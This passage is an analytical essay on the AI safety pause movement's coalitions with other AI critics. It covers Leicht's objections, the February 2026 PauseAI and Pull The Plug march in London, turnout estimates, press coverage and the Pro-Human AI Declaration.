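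3. Nobody can see the risk of extinction fall, so leaders have no victories to show their members and no agreed measure that would justify a new demand.
4. The members' other grievances will therefore take over, and the movement will press for laws that do little about catastrophic risk.
5. Politicians take public anger seriously when they believe it is spontaneous. If AI safety donors pay to organise it, opponents can dismiss all of it as manufactured, including the genuine part.
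6. Most people know little about AI safety, so they will judge researchers and policy groups by the protesters they see on the news, some of whom will look like cranks.

He concluded that donors and policy organisations should keep well away. He preferred small groups that each speak for one set of people on one subject, such as artists on copyright or workers on labour law. His model was Encode, a youth organisation that had made progress on legislation against child sexual abuse material. Groups like these never call for a pause, so they can't make that demand less clear, but someone else would then have to persuade the public to want a pause.

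Leicht's point about changing demands fits PauseAI less well than it fits most AI safety organisations. He admired the Brexit campaign for uniting people with very different motives behind one large, simple demand, and said AI safety had nothing comparable. PauseAI had been making such a demand since 2023. Leicht anticipated this objection and argued that a pause at GPT-4's level would be unworkable by 2025, but PauseAI had already dropped GPT-4 from its headline demand and was still asking for a halt.

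One of Leicht's readers also questioned the lesson he drew from Brexit. Much of the Brexit coalition had since reassembled under the same leader, with new demands and the complaint that elites had thwarted the old one. A populist movement can apparently change its demands quite easily. The reader thought this made Leicht's wider worry more serious, since demands that keep growing do not usually lead to good policy.

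John Sherman, a former television producer who presents videos about AI risk for the public, was much angrier. He asked what right a small group in San Francisco had to decide who could discuss a danger to his children. Leicht answered that he welcomed public engagement and opposed only efforts to cultivate it as a strategy. He wrote that activists didn't need to build a movement if people were rising up by themselves, and probably shouldn't build one if people weren't.

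This leaves out the most common case, in which organisers prepare for years and an event then brings the public to them. Social Change Lab, the British group behind the 2026 trial of AI messages, had described this pattern in *Where is the AI safety movement?*, published by Waging Nonviolence in June 2025. The lab said that disasters and scandals mostly amplify existing movements, as Chernobyl did for the anti-nuclear movement.

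### What would test the premises

Most of these premises are empirical. The main exception is the judgement about which laws do little for safety. Leicht thinks a pause would backfire, so he and Holly Elmore could look at the same law and disagree about whether other interests had captured the movement that won it.

The message tests support his premise about recruitment, since the extinction message came last in both the American and British trials. Nobody seems to have tested his premise about manufactured support. Researchers could show legislators' staff a batch of letters about an AI bill, tell half the staff that a donor-funded group had organised them, and ask everyone how much weight they would give the letters.

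Leicht relied on a single case, a 2025 vote in which 99 American senators chose to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws after the populist commentator Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn voiced popular opposition to it. Leicht thought the opposition succeeded because it was plainly genuine. PauseAI had also campaigned against the ban, but he argued in a footnote that this did no harm only because Bannon's push was so much bigger. The vote is just as consistent with senators not caring who organised the phone calls.

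On the other side of the argument, PauseAI's leaders, Da Rui and Fournes (2026), recall in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them but asked for more public support. The anecdote concerns one politician, and they told it while appealing for donations. It suggests that she wanted to see voters who cared, but it doesn't show how she would regard voters whom a campaign had organised.

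An experiment could test the premise about cranks by measuring how much people trust a policy institute after reading about a disruptive protest, and whether sharing a funder with the protesters affects that trust. There is some evidence from other causes. Insulate Britain blocked major roads and was unpopular, but Social Change Lab credits it with making home insulation a prominent issue, and more moderate groups then won real policy changes. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates in this way, but he thinks it works only when the public can tell them apart, which he considered very unlikely if the same donors funded both.

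Events since then have made them harder to tell apart. Two months after his essay, a founder of Stop AI allegedly made threats. Police arrested a man after the April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home, which PauseAI condemned. He had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over about two years.

PauseAI has also struggled to separate itself from PauseAI US. When da Rui and Fournes pointed out that the two had different leaders, a reader replied that the public would credit or blame each for the other's actions unless one changed its name. PauseAI later withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US. Readers of *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* quote PauseAI's explanation that attacking people's character goes against its commitment to nonviolence. But Leicht predicted that protesters would make researchers and policy experts lose credibility, and none of these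 episodes shows that a legislator stopped listening to those experts.

### The climate comparison and the big tent

Cathy Rogers, a research consultant at Social Change Lab, thought AI campaigners could learn from the climate movement, which is at least as mixed as theirs. She told Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (November 2025) that some climate groups try to change how the whole public thinks, some fight local campaigns, and others buy shares in energy companies or work to elect green candidates. These groups often disagree, but she thought their shared goal of slowing and reversing global heating made the movement coherent enough to attract large numbers of people.

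Climate campaigners can find a shared goal more easily because greenhouse gases are easy to add up. A resident who gets traffic out of her street because the fumes hurt her son's lungs also cuts carbon emissions, even if she never thinks about the climate. A parent who gets a deepfake app banned protects children, but probably does nothing to stop an AI system from escaping human control. Leicht had made a similar point about road safety, where campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits and check both against deaths.

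Rogers wasn't sure that AI's critics could ever agree on one goal, though she thought regular meetings might help. Her organisation had proposed a goal in its June article, where it urged campaigners to connect the Hollywood writers' strike and wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition with insiders' warnings about extinction. The goal was for people and governments to set the rules for AI, guided by transparency, fairness and accountability. Almost everyone who protests about AI could accept that, including people who want companies to keep training larger models under better rules.

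PauseAI US had a more specific goal and required members to support it. Felix De Simone, its organising director, who had started out in environmental policy, described the group to Transformer as a big tent. Anyone can join, whatever worries them about AI, if they agree with its proposed solutions. Elmore had described her coalition in much the same way in 2024. The rule directly addresses Leicht's fear of capture, because someone who only wants retraining schemes has no claim to redirect a group whose members have all accepted a pause.

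The rule can't control what members talk about. A director of PauseAI Australia, which belongs to the separate international organisation, estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other grievances. The chapter therefore keeps its message to politicians and journalists focused on extinction. The director also called the risk of PauseAI becoming simply an anti-AI group "a real one".

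The rule also doesn't apply to the organisations that PauseAI US works with. PauseAI US reports on its fundraising page that it coordinates with representatives of SAG-AFTRA, who evidently didn't have to back a pause first, and tries to "add an x-risk dimension" to their concerns about digital identity.

### Allies who disagree about the facts

Minh Nguyen left climate activism for AI safety in 2021 and now works for a company that evaluates AI systems. He warned Transformer that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would be overwhelmed by passionate people who badly misunderstood the situation, and gave the water use of data centres as an example.

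Both sides can be right about water if they are talking about different quantities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new data centre would use two million litres a day in a town that now uses ten million. A resident could correctly object that this would raise the town's demand by a fifth, while an AI researcher replies, also correctly, that it is a tiny share of what the country's farms use. They disagree only if the resident claims that data centres are draining the whole country, or if the researcher treats the national figure as an answer to the concern about the town's supply.

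PauseAI US's rule doesn't help here, since a person can sincerely support a pause and still turn up with a placard that gets the water figures wrong. The organisers can correct an ally in public, which is insulting, or leave the mistake for opponents to find. When somebody raises data centres, PauseAI Australia tries to stick to the facts and then brings the conversation back to extinction. That may work in a politician's office but would be difficult at a rally of residents who came about water. Rogers thought technical people underestimated the public's ability to follow complicated subjects, and she found some of them rude about it.

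### What people mean by "pause"

Allies can also disagree about what they are asking for without noticing. The AI researcher Andrew Critch called this kind of coalition a "conflationary alliance" in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023). Over about ten years, he had asked some thirty people, mostly academics, what they meant by "consciousness". He remembered 17 different answers, including introspection, being awake, feeling pleasure and pain, and knowing where one's limbs are. When he told people what the others had said, more than 80% seemed surprised.

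Nearly all of them valued whatever they were describing, so they could agree that conscious beings deserve protection. Critch called this a conflationary alliance, because its members conflate several ideas under one word. The confusion helps such an alliance grow, since each extra meaning brings in the people who care about it. A precise definition would split the members into factions, so an alliance that lasts tends to resist definitions, whether on purpose or out of habit. Critch took few notes and reported the interviews from memory, so the count of 17 is rough. One reader who criticised his method still found the concept valuable.

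"Pause" could work in the same way. Three people marching behind the same banner might want the following:

| Who wants a pause | What should stop | When it could start again |
|---|---|---|
| An artist | Training on her pictures | When companies ask her permission and pay her |
| A union | Replacing its members with AI | When employers sign a contract that protects jobs |
| An activist who fears extinction | Training more powerful general AI anywhere in the world | When researchers know how to keep such systems under control |

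AI companies and employers could satisfy artists and unions without stopping the training of larger models. Pause and Stop-AI activists would then have fewer people marching with them.

A coalition can have mixed motives without being conflationary. The claims handler from the earlier example wants a pause for a different reason from the extinction activist, but both mean the same thing by it, at least until the halt ends, so he fits PauseAI US's big tent. Organisers can find out which kind of coalition they have by asking each ally what should stop and when it could resume. Polls are a poor substitute for asking allies directly. PauseAI US describes its supporters as part of "the 70% of Americans who want to Pause AI", but unless a pollster defines "pause", respondents can have any of the three meanings in mind.

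In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez used "pause" in yet another sense, presenting their AI Data Center Moratorium Act as a "reasonable pause" in AI development. The bill would ban building data centres until Congress passed laws to make AI safe and effective, share its economic gains and stop it from raising utility bills. Companies could meanwhile keep training models in their existing data centres.

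Shakeel Hashim pointed out in Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* that the bill never defined "safe" or "effective". He also noted that one of its sponsors, Sanders, spoke at length about the risk that AI could kill everyone, while the other, Ocasio-Cortez, called immigration enforcement, deepfakes and electricity costs "existential". Hashim concluded that traditional safety concerns were "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI.

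Leicht saw the bill as the capture he had predicted. In *Press Play To Continue*, published that month, he argued that a pause could pass only as the lowest common denominator of an anti-AI "omnicause". Campaigners on jobs and the environment had larger lobbies than those on extinction, he wrote, so they would win any trade-off over the details. Politicians hurrying to claim a victory before the next presidential primaries would pass a national ban and postpone the treaty. He thought this would be worse than no pause, because computing power, money and researchers would move to countries that had not paused, some of which might not be democracies.

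The bill is only modest evidence for this. Hashim gave it virtually no chance of becoming law, so nobody had to bargain over its details, and one of its two sponsors took the risk of extinction more seriously than almost anyone else in Congress. But it does show that a politician can share the activists' fear and still leave out the treaty their plan depends on.

### Why stay outside?

Transformer published the most direct reply to Leicht, *The AI safety movement needs normies*, in April 2026, after many people on social media had cheered the attack on Altman's home. "Normies" are ordinary people outside the AI safety world. The article's author thought that a small technical community had raised the alarm before building a coalition that could turn people's anger into political action.

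Alex McCoy, who heads the left coalition at the advocacy group Humans First, argued that Congress will legislate on AI and that the organised groups that turn up will shape the result. If the AI safety community stays away, he said, "its concerns will be left out." It can't outspend an industry whose political network claims to have raised $140 million, so it needs allies with votes. *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar case on the grounds that the populist movement "is happening regardless".

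McCoy's warning is too strong if it means that absent groups always get nothing. Safety advocates helped bring about President Biden's 2023 executive order and Britain's AI Security Institute without a mass movement, but President Trump rescinded the order. Da Rui and Fournes argue that when a government acts overnight without public backing, the next government can undo its work just as quickly. That is a better reason to seek allies than McCoy's. Even so, joining a coalition guarantees little to a junior partner. Safety advocates would need something the larger groups want, such as expertise or money, before they could insist on a treaty.

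Sherman wanted them to "take side roads to get to the destination". He fears extinction most, but he would run "full speed ahead" towards people worried about their children or a local data centre. Transformer illustrates this with an imaginary family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about AI at his office, a data centre is going up behind the school, one child spends hours on ChatGPT, and another is thinking of leaving college to work in construction. Sherman hoped to recruit people like this to talk to their neighbours, who would trust them more than experts.

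Sherman's career also illustrates Leicht's worry about association. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, hired him to lead its public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want AI development shut down.

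McCoy tried to join the causes more closely than Sherman did. He called lost jobs, surveillance and data centres symptoms of one disease, the unaccountable power of billionaire investors and executives. A reader of his article objected that losing control of an AI means the system acts against its overseers, whoever they are. A publicly owned laboratory with excellent labour relations could make the same technical mistake as a private one. McCoy's argument may help people work together against the companies, but it gives no reason to stop training more powerful systems once the companies have better owners.

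### The fear of becoming a left-wing cause

Another reader liked much of the article but complained that it sought support only from the left. The reader argued that if AI safety were bundled with progressive causes, it would become a partisan issue and could not sway a right-wing administration. Trump supporters, in this reader's view, could be just as alarmed by mass unemployment, and by living on state payments with no chance to get ahead through hard work, if campaigners used their language. The reader cited the conservatives who had helped resist Senator Mike Lee's plan to sell public land.

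The complaint fairly describes the article, which relied on McCoy, whose job is to organise the left, and praised Sanders for getting there first. De Simone of PauseAI US had already warned about polarisation, telling Transformer in 2025 that climate change had become polarised in the United States and that "we need to avoid this outcome at all costs". His group advertises itself as a coalition of all political affiliations.

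By the spring of 2026, positions on AI still did not follow party lines neatly. Bannon and Blackburn had opposed the ban on state AI laws from the right, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley expressed sympathy with the concerns behind the data-centre bill. Moderate Democrats such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected the bill within hours. Leicht thought that drawing support from both the populist left and right was a problem of its own, because such an alliance frightens the centrists whose votes most laws need.

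Safety advocates could not count on the left either. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes a March 2026 congressional primary in North Carolina in which Representative Valerie Foushee narrowly beat Nida Allam, whom Sanders had endorsed. Foushee's backers included a political fund led by Brad Carson, a prominent AI safety advocate.

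## February 2026: the joint march in London

Leicht and his critics had argued about what would happen to the demand for a pause once people with other grievances joined. PauseAI UK tried such an alliance on Saturday 28 February 2026, when it marched through London with Pull The Plug, a new British group concerned mainly with AI's present harms.

### What Pull The Plug wanted

Frieda Lurken, who had helped found Extinction Rebellion, set up Pull The Plug in late 2025 with Harry Atkinson, who had worked as a story editor in film. Lurken told Transformer that there were "good points on both sides" of the quarrel between safety and ethics campaigners. She thought people could discuss both AI's current effects on their lives and less likely but very serious future dangers.

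Around the time of the march, Pull The Plug wrote on its website about lost jobs, copied art, discrimination, and teenagers who use chatbots for mental health support. It also mentioned experts' fears that AI might go "rogue" once essential infrastructure depended on it. In *About Us*, the group denies being against AI but objects to a handful of American companies controlling it.

Pull The Plug wants the British government to pay for citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out whatever they decide. In a citizens' assembly, a small group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lottery to represent the population, hears from experts and then makes recommendations. If ministers refuse, Pull The Plug plans to set one up itself. Climate campaigners have often asked for assemblies too, without much success.

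An assembly is a way of reaching a decision, and it might not choose a pause. If an assembly voted, for example, to keep chatbots out of schools and allow AI in hospitals, but never discussed the training of larger models, Pull The Plug would have won and PauseAI would have gained nothing. PauseAI also wants AI under democratic control before training resumes, so it could welcome an assembly, but it would have to persuade the members to support a pause. When Pull The Plug called another march for 5 December 2026, it again asked for democratic oversight and regulation (Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*).

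### Two sign-up pages and two demands

Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK found Pull The Plug's organisers sincere and good to work with, but he kept the groups' identities separate so that PauseAI's message would stay focused on the risks of future AI. Each group had its own sign-up page, placards and demand.

On its page, PauseAI demanded that the head of every AI company "publicly state their support for a pause in principle". They would be promising to support a pause if every other company and country paused at the same time and independent auditors checked compliance with a treaty. PauseAI saw these statements as the first step towards the treaty. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already told the journalist Emily Chang that he would support such a pause. The heads of the other two leading companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, had not made the commitment.

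This is a mild demand, because an executive can accept it and keep training until everyone else stops. But it suits a street campaign. Leicht had complained that AI safety leaders would have no victories to show their members, and a statement from Altman would be a victory that anyone could check. Neither the demand nor the halt itself offered much to someone marching about copied pictures.

PauseAI used the event's joint name, "March Against the Machines", in the title of what was apparently an earlier version of the page, when 24 people had registered. By the time 92 had registered, it had changed the title to "AI Safety March", but it still told readers that groups with different concerns would march together.

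Pull The Plug invited young people, workers and parents through a separate sign-up form, *March Against The Machines*, in which it promised free food and asked the government for citizens' assemblies. The form mentioned neither PauseAI nor a pause, so someone who signed up there could have arrived without knowing that one of the organisers wanted AI training to stop.

PauseAI still talked about jobs, even though the groups were kept apart. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, a review of its work, the group says it focuses on human-level and superhuman AI but uses automation and autonomous weapons to lead into the subject of extinction, because people find them easier to imagine. It considers its name a safeguard, since a group called PauseAI would find it hard to stop calling for a pause.

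### Doubts before the march

Miller announced the plan on an online AI safety forum and asked for opinions. In his experience, most people in the field liked the idea of big-tent protests but had misgivings when they had to work with groups that didn't emphasise existential risk.

One reader questioned whether even the idea was that popular, and said many people worried that what Critch had called "conflationary alliances" would backfire. The reply cited only conversations with "quite a few people" who thought other worries about AI could add force to shared policy goals.

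The commenter who objected in the most detail argued that a coalition can't be useful until the public understands the danger. People need to grasp that the laboratories are trying to build something more capable than any human, that nobody knows how to reliably control what such a system would want, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. Listeners tend to imagine a better chatbot instead, and the commenter thought that talking about unrelated present harms distracted more than it helped.

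The commenter would have felt differently if a useful and politically realistic policy had only needed more supporters. But the commenter thought the policies that would help enough were drastic, such as forbidding private individuals to own more than eight of the chips used to train AI, and that voters would accept them only if they had a fairly accurate picture of the risk. This argument is strong when applied to the treaty PauseAI ultimately wants, but it has less force against the demand PauseAI took to London, which asked each executive only for a public statement.

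Another reader expected binding assemblies to be a disaster, given how badly much of the public had misjudged vaccines, genetically modified crops and nuclear power. Someone replied that assembly members are paid for their time and study a subject in depth, so they can reach better-informed views than the general public. Readers also wanted to know who ran Pull The Plug, because its website named no organisers. Its team page now gives five people's first names.

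### From OpenAI's office to a church hall

The marchers gathered outside OpenAI's London office, near King's Cross, and walked to the offices of Meta, Google DeepMind and Google, stopping for speeches at each. According to Real Media, their supporters included Mad Youth Organise, which wants a tax on large technology companies to pay for mental health programmes, and Black Sox, which campaigns for fairer treatment of Africa and the Global South.

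Outside Meta, the host, Lydia, asked the crowd whether they trusted technology companies to protect their jobs, data and children. They shouted "no!" each time. Jobs and children were the two themes that had done best in the American message test a few months earlier. But people who shouted "no" could have wanted different things, such as a union contract, a privacy law or an age limit on chatbots.

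The speakers were just as varied. Irina Tavera, PauseAI's organising director, warned about autonomous weapons and used the history of nuclear weapons to argue that countries can choose to cooperate. Rachael Kent, a lecturer at King's College London, had won £1.5 billion from Apple on behalf of 36 million App Store customers. She spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI, though she wanted regulators to audit algorithms and punish companies for harm. Tom Stoneham, a philosopher at the University of York, talked about electricity, comparing the 50 gigawatts requested for about 140 planned British data centres with the country's peak demand of 45 gigawatts on the coldest day of that February.

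Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI Global, had left the AI industry over its dangers after twelve years. Outside DeepMind, he told the marchers that they disagreed about many things but had all reached the same conclusion, "slow down". He probably overstated their agreement. A musician called Andy told Transformer that he wanted a licensing scheme to allow only legitimate uses of AI. Such a scheme would not require companies to train new models more slowly.

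Three picture-book authors and illustrators came to the march together. One had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything", and complained that AI was "scraping our work and regurgitating it and replacing us". A company could partly settle that complaint by licensing the work. Her friend imagined a time when people wouldn't need to make creative work at all, a worry that would be harder to settle. A pause could delay that, which gave her a reason to support PauseAI's demand, but Transformer doesn't report whether she did.

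People with more traditional AI safety concerns came too. Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence, doubted that current models were capable of anything catastrophic. His main fear was still of being turned into a paperclip, as in Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips. Transformer's reporter had expected everyone to be talking about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which dominated that week's AI news, but the marchers the reporter asked had not been following it. This suggests that the organisers had reached people outside the usual AI policy audience.

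Afterwards, dozens of people went to a church hall in Bloomsbury for an assembly run by Assemble, a group that promotes citizens' assemblies. They sat at about a dozen tables and discussed what worried them about AI and what to do about it. One person from each table reported to the room, and someone then summarised the reports.

*Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026) describes a participant's table of six, where three people worried mostly about extinction and three mostly about other things. Their spokesperson mentioned extinction first and then a long list of other concerns, as did the final summary. Extinction, the main worry of half the table, had become one item among many, although nobody had tried to suppress it. Another table reported that the only thing everyone there could agree on was that people should be able to hide the AI buttons in apps such as WhatsApp.

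A reader of that account pointed out that people who have just marched in a protest are not a representative sample of the public, which defeats the purpose of a citizens' assembly. Another thought the exercise could still help a movement, because people who talk face to face remember more, make friends and are more likely to come back. Real Media reported that Pull The Plug would promote the plans made at the assembly, so it was better placed than PauseAI to benefit.

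### How many came, and with whom

Transformer estimated peak attendance at 300, while Pull The Plug counted 500 people over the whole day, including the assembly. PauseAI (2026) reported more than 300 in its press release. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* also gives a rough guess of 300, with an 80% chance that the true number was between 200 and 500.

Other counts varied more. Real Media reported "around a couple of hundred" people. In *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, Spectator columnist Evans (2026) counted 100 at the opening rally, when others may still have been on their way. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) claimed thousands marched, which no other account supports.

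Even 200 people would have been far more than the few dozen at PauseAI's London protest the previous summer, but PauseAI brought only some of them. One participant guessed, mainly from sign-ups on the events site Luma, that Pull The Plug's supporters outnumbered PauseAI's by three to one. If so, PauseAI brought a quarter of the crowd. *One year of PauseAI UK* says the two groups were equal in number. The table gives rough estimates of PauseAI's turnout on each assumption, leaving aside people who belonged to neither group.

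| Total marchers | PauseAI's turnout at three to one | PauseAI's turnout if equal |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 100 |
| 300 | 75 | 150 |
| 500 | 125 | 250 |

Of 300 marchers, PauseAI would have brought about 75 if the guess of three to one is right, and 150 if the two groups were equal. PauseAI UK says that attendance at its protests has doubled roughly every seven months. At that rate, the 60 or so people at its summer protest would have become about 130 by the march eight months later. PauseAI's own turnout therefore kept pace with that rate if the groups were equal, but barely grew if the ratio was three to one.

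Neither claim is very reliable. The participant who guessed three to one admired PauseAI's organisers and had no obvious reason to play down their turnout, but registrations are a poor guide to attendance. Pull The Plug also took sign-ups on its own form, and if the Luma figures left those out, PauseAI's share might have been even smaller. PauseAI UK was asking for donations when it published its review, so it had a reason to present the partnership as equal.

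*Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* estimates that half the placards carried PauseAI's messages, a third carried Pull The Plug's, and the rest were homemade. These shares don't show how many marchers belonged to each group, because organisers handed out placards at the start and anyone could carry one.

### Two disappointed marchers

That author had never been to a protest before. They expect superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it, but otherwise think AI will be good for humanity. They came to support a pause in principle and liked the PauseAI placards and Fournes's speech. But most of the other speeches seemed "frankly dumb" to them, including one about monopolies and another that objected to nuclear power for data centres. To the author, the march felt like "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing". They would consider another PauseAI protest, but probably not one held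 jointly with a group they disliked.

In *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, a critic of the industry made nearly the opposite complaint. The critic regards "AI" as a marketing term for many different technologies, often badly used, and as a way of preserving old forms of power. The critic heard "a lot of AI hype" from the speakers and organisers, who seemed to treat AI as a transformative technology that might be wonderful with moderation. The critic thought that talk of AGI as a threat to humanity was far removed from how most people experience AI, and that it was futile to ask companies to embrace regulation when the economic system rewards their current behaviour.

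Both had walked the same route and heard speeches from the same programme. Each probably paid most attention to the arguments they disliked, but the speakers did give both something to object to. The critic was also annoyed that PauseAI appeared to be an equal partner, while the extinction-focused marcher thought the other groups had drowned PauseAI out. Their accounts can't show what most of the crowd thought, but they do show that a joint platform can put off committed people from both camps, even when each group keeps its own demand.

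Some readers thought the first marcher should have expected a left-wing event, because the left has more experience organising protests. Another reader, a vegetarian, thought the problem went beyond left and right, and imagined a campaign against mink farms over flu risk that turned into a general protest against factory farming. This reader would agree with both causes and still expect similar problems.

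PauseAI's supporters took at least one complaint seriously. The first marcher found the crowd's chant of "Techbros, back in the basement!" insulting. Members of PauseAI UK's group chat argued for days about whether "techbro" was a useful word, and according to one participant, those who wanted to stop using it seemed to win.

### Two people who liked it

A full-time PauseAI volunteer who had left AI research mostly agreed with the first marcher's description but thought the partnership was worth it, because more people had come and the "dilution cost was low". The volunteer also argued that worry about losing power over one's own life could lead naturally to worry about humanity losing control of AI. The larger crowd is well documented, but if three-quarters of it came with Pull The Plug, most of the marchers had signed up for a different demand.

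The Extinction Rebellion volunteer, a mother and creative worker, was more enthusiastic. She wrote that the marchers "were asking for a pause", by which she meant stopping "long enough for people to decide together what we are building". The word "pause" had reached the placards and her account through PauseAI's name, but she used it in a different sense from the group. Her pause could end once a citizens' assembly had made its decisions, while PauseAI's would have to last at least until someone knew how to control a superintelligence.

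She also met a passer-by who asked what the marchers' demands were and what she feared most about AI. She thought first of warfare and surveillance but decided to start with something more tangible, the energy and water that data centres use. The man asked whether she worried about jobs for her son, then admitted he was worried about his own job. He was a lawyer who used AI every day to draft documents, and he said it sometimes wrote better than he did.

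Like the claims handler, the lawyer had a direct interest in preventing a more capable model. PauseAI's demand might have appealed to him, but the volunteer does not say whether she explained it. She says they parted agreeing that society should be discussing these questions now.

### What the press reported

The extinction-focused marcher wanted to see the news coverage before deciding whether going had been a mistake. The organisers and their supporters gave reporters different accounts of what the crowd wanted, each attributing one group's demand to everybody. PauseAI said in its press release that more than 300 people had marched to demand that chief executives support a pause. Global Action Plan, an environmental charity that supported the march, said in *Campaigners unite to stop dirty data centres* (2026) that hundreds had called for citizens' assemblies.

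MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026), a summary for people who follow regulation professionally, mentioned both citizens' assemblies and a global pause on frontier research. It said the whole coalition wanted the pause, whereas PauseAI's press release had used almost identical words to describe only PauseAI UK.

Transformer said that PauseAI wants a pause in frontier AI development and quoted Fournes's call to slow down. Real Media presented the march as a call for regulation and mentioned Hassabis's support for a pause. Evans, who mocked the whole event, reported a chant of "It's not too late to regulate" and another predicting that "Big AI" would kill everyone, but no demand for a pause. None of these four reports mentioned that PauseAI was asking company heads to back a pause in principle.

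Other coverage was about data centres. The day before the march, Reuters' *UK activists plan protests over climate, social impacts of AI data centres* (2026) listed it among two days of protests coordinated by Global Action Plan. A caption by the photographer Sangiuliano, in *‘March Against The Machines’ in London, UK*, described a protest against data centre expansion. PauseAI UK lists MIT Technology Review, The Independent and The Wall Street Journal among the outlets that covered the march. The disappointed marcher called MIT Technology Review's coverage "mixed" and thought that of SWLondoner, a local site, was surprisingly positive. The PauseAI volunteer thought news about Iran and about Anthropic's dispute with the government had reduced coverage.

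PauseAI's message had come across more clearly in the summer of 2025, at a much smaller protest outside DeepMind where it staged a mock trial of the company. Loubser's article in the Islington Tribune, *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*, had the demand in its headline and the danger of everybody dying in its opening sentence. This was only one local newspaper, and a mock trial gives a reporter an obvious story. But PauseAI had organised that protest alone, so Loubser did not have to choose between its demand and those of other groups.

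## March to August 2026: unions, parents and a campaign about jobs

Four days after the London march, the Future of Life Institute, which had written the 2023 pause letter, released a statement supported by unions, churches, conservative commentators and parents' groups. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has a preamble and 33 principles, one of which would prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Its supporters all endorsed the same text, so it is easier to tell what they agreed on than it is for the London marchers, who had walked together behind two separate demands.

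### The meeting in New Orleans

The institute dates the meeting that approved the Declaration to 26–28 January 2026. Nguyen (2026) reports in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that about 90 people came to a hotel in New Orleans without knowing who else would be there. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, had invited union representatives, church leaders, progressives and supporters of President Trump, but nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's Futures Program, said corporate interests tended to dominate such events.

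The Future of Life Institute's list of attendees includes Holly Elmore of PauseAI US and Sunny Glottmann of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which is linked to America's largest federation of unions. Three of the guests, Megan Garcia, Julianna Arnold and Joann Bogard, were mothers who blamed technology companies for the death of a child. Civil liberties groups that work on AI's present harms also sent people, as did Encode, the youth organisation that Leicht had cited as a model of campaigning on one subject at a time.

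According to Nguyen, 94% of those present approved even the least popular principle, which would leave about five dissenters out of 90. But many of the guests worked for AI safety organisations, and the few from unions and parents' groups could have voted against the superintelligence principle without changing the figure much.

### What the Declaration asks for

| Subject | What the Declaration asks for | What it leaves open |
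|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support | At what point a company is developing superintelligence |
| Work | Widely shared gains, and democratic support for decisions about how AI transforms work | Layoffs, collective bargaining and retraining |
| Creative work | Rights over personal data in training sets, and labels on AI content that people could mistake for human work | Copyright, consent and payment |
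| Children | A ban on exploiting children's emotional attachment, tests of chatbots before release, and criminal penalties for some executives | Which products aimed at children to prohibit |

The preamble, which the institute wrote itself, accuses AI companies of a "race to replace" people, first as creators, counsellors, caregivers and companions and then in most jobs. The principles give creators much less than the preamble suggests. An actor might use the principle on personal data against a company that had trained a model on her face or voice. The illustrator from the earlier example would get labels on AI pictures, but no right to refuse or charge for the use of her drawings in training.

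The ban on superintelligence also differs from PauseAI's demand. PauseAI wants companies to stop training the most powerful general systems now, while the institute neither defined superintelligence nor set a limit on computing power. Under the ban, a company could still train a model that handles insurance claims better than any person and replace its claims handlers, because it could truthfully say that the model was not superintelligent.

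Two further principles narrow the gap. The first would bar companies from designing systems to improve themselves autonomously, which would block the loop that Barten and Meindertsma feared in 2023. The second would require companies to get independent reviewers' approval before developing highly autonomous systems, unless people could obviously control them. Depending on how strict the reviewers were, they might refuse most of the training runs that PauseAI wants to stop, or approve them all.

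### What the unions and parents agreed to

Signing committed an organisation to rather little. The Future of Life Institute wrote that signatories "agree with the spirit of the following principles", so a union could sign in good faith even if it disliked several of the 33.

The institute's announcement, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), lists the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the parents' group Parents RISE! among the Declaration's supporting organisations. The list is only a selection and does not mention PauseAI US, so Elmore's attendance is the clearest connection between the Declaration and the pause groups. Nguyen names individual SAG-AFTRA members as signatories but not the union, so it is less certain what SAG-AFTRA agreed to as an organisation.

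The AFL-CIO did not sign, although the Future of Life Institute at first told reporters that it had. The Future of Life Institute then corrected the signatory's name to the Tech Institute, a separate body. The Tech Institute attached its own statement supporting "the spirit" of the principles and affirming the need for their five general headings, such as keeping humans in charge and protecting the human experience. The statement did not mention superintelligence.

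It then set out eight policies, including stronger rights to bargain collectively, limits on harmful uses of AI at work, copyright protection, better training, and a say for workers in AI research and development. None of them is a halt, and a union could get all eight while companies trained larger models every year. The Tech Institute did warn against accepting that AI adoption is inevitable, and it wanted workers to help decide "when and how" companies develop the technology. A pause activist could use the word "when" to argue that companies should wait.

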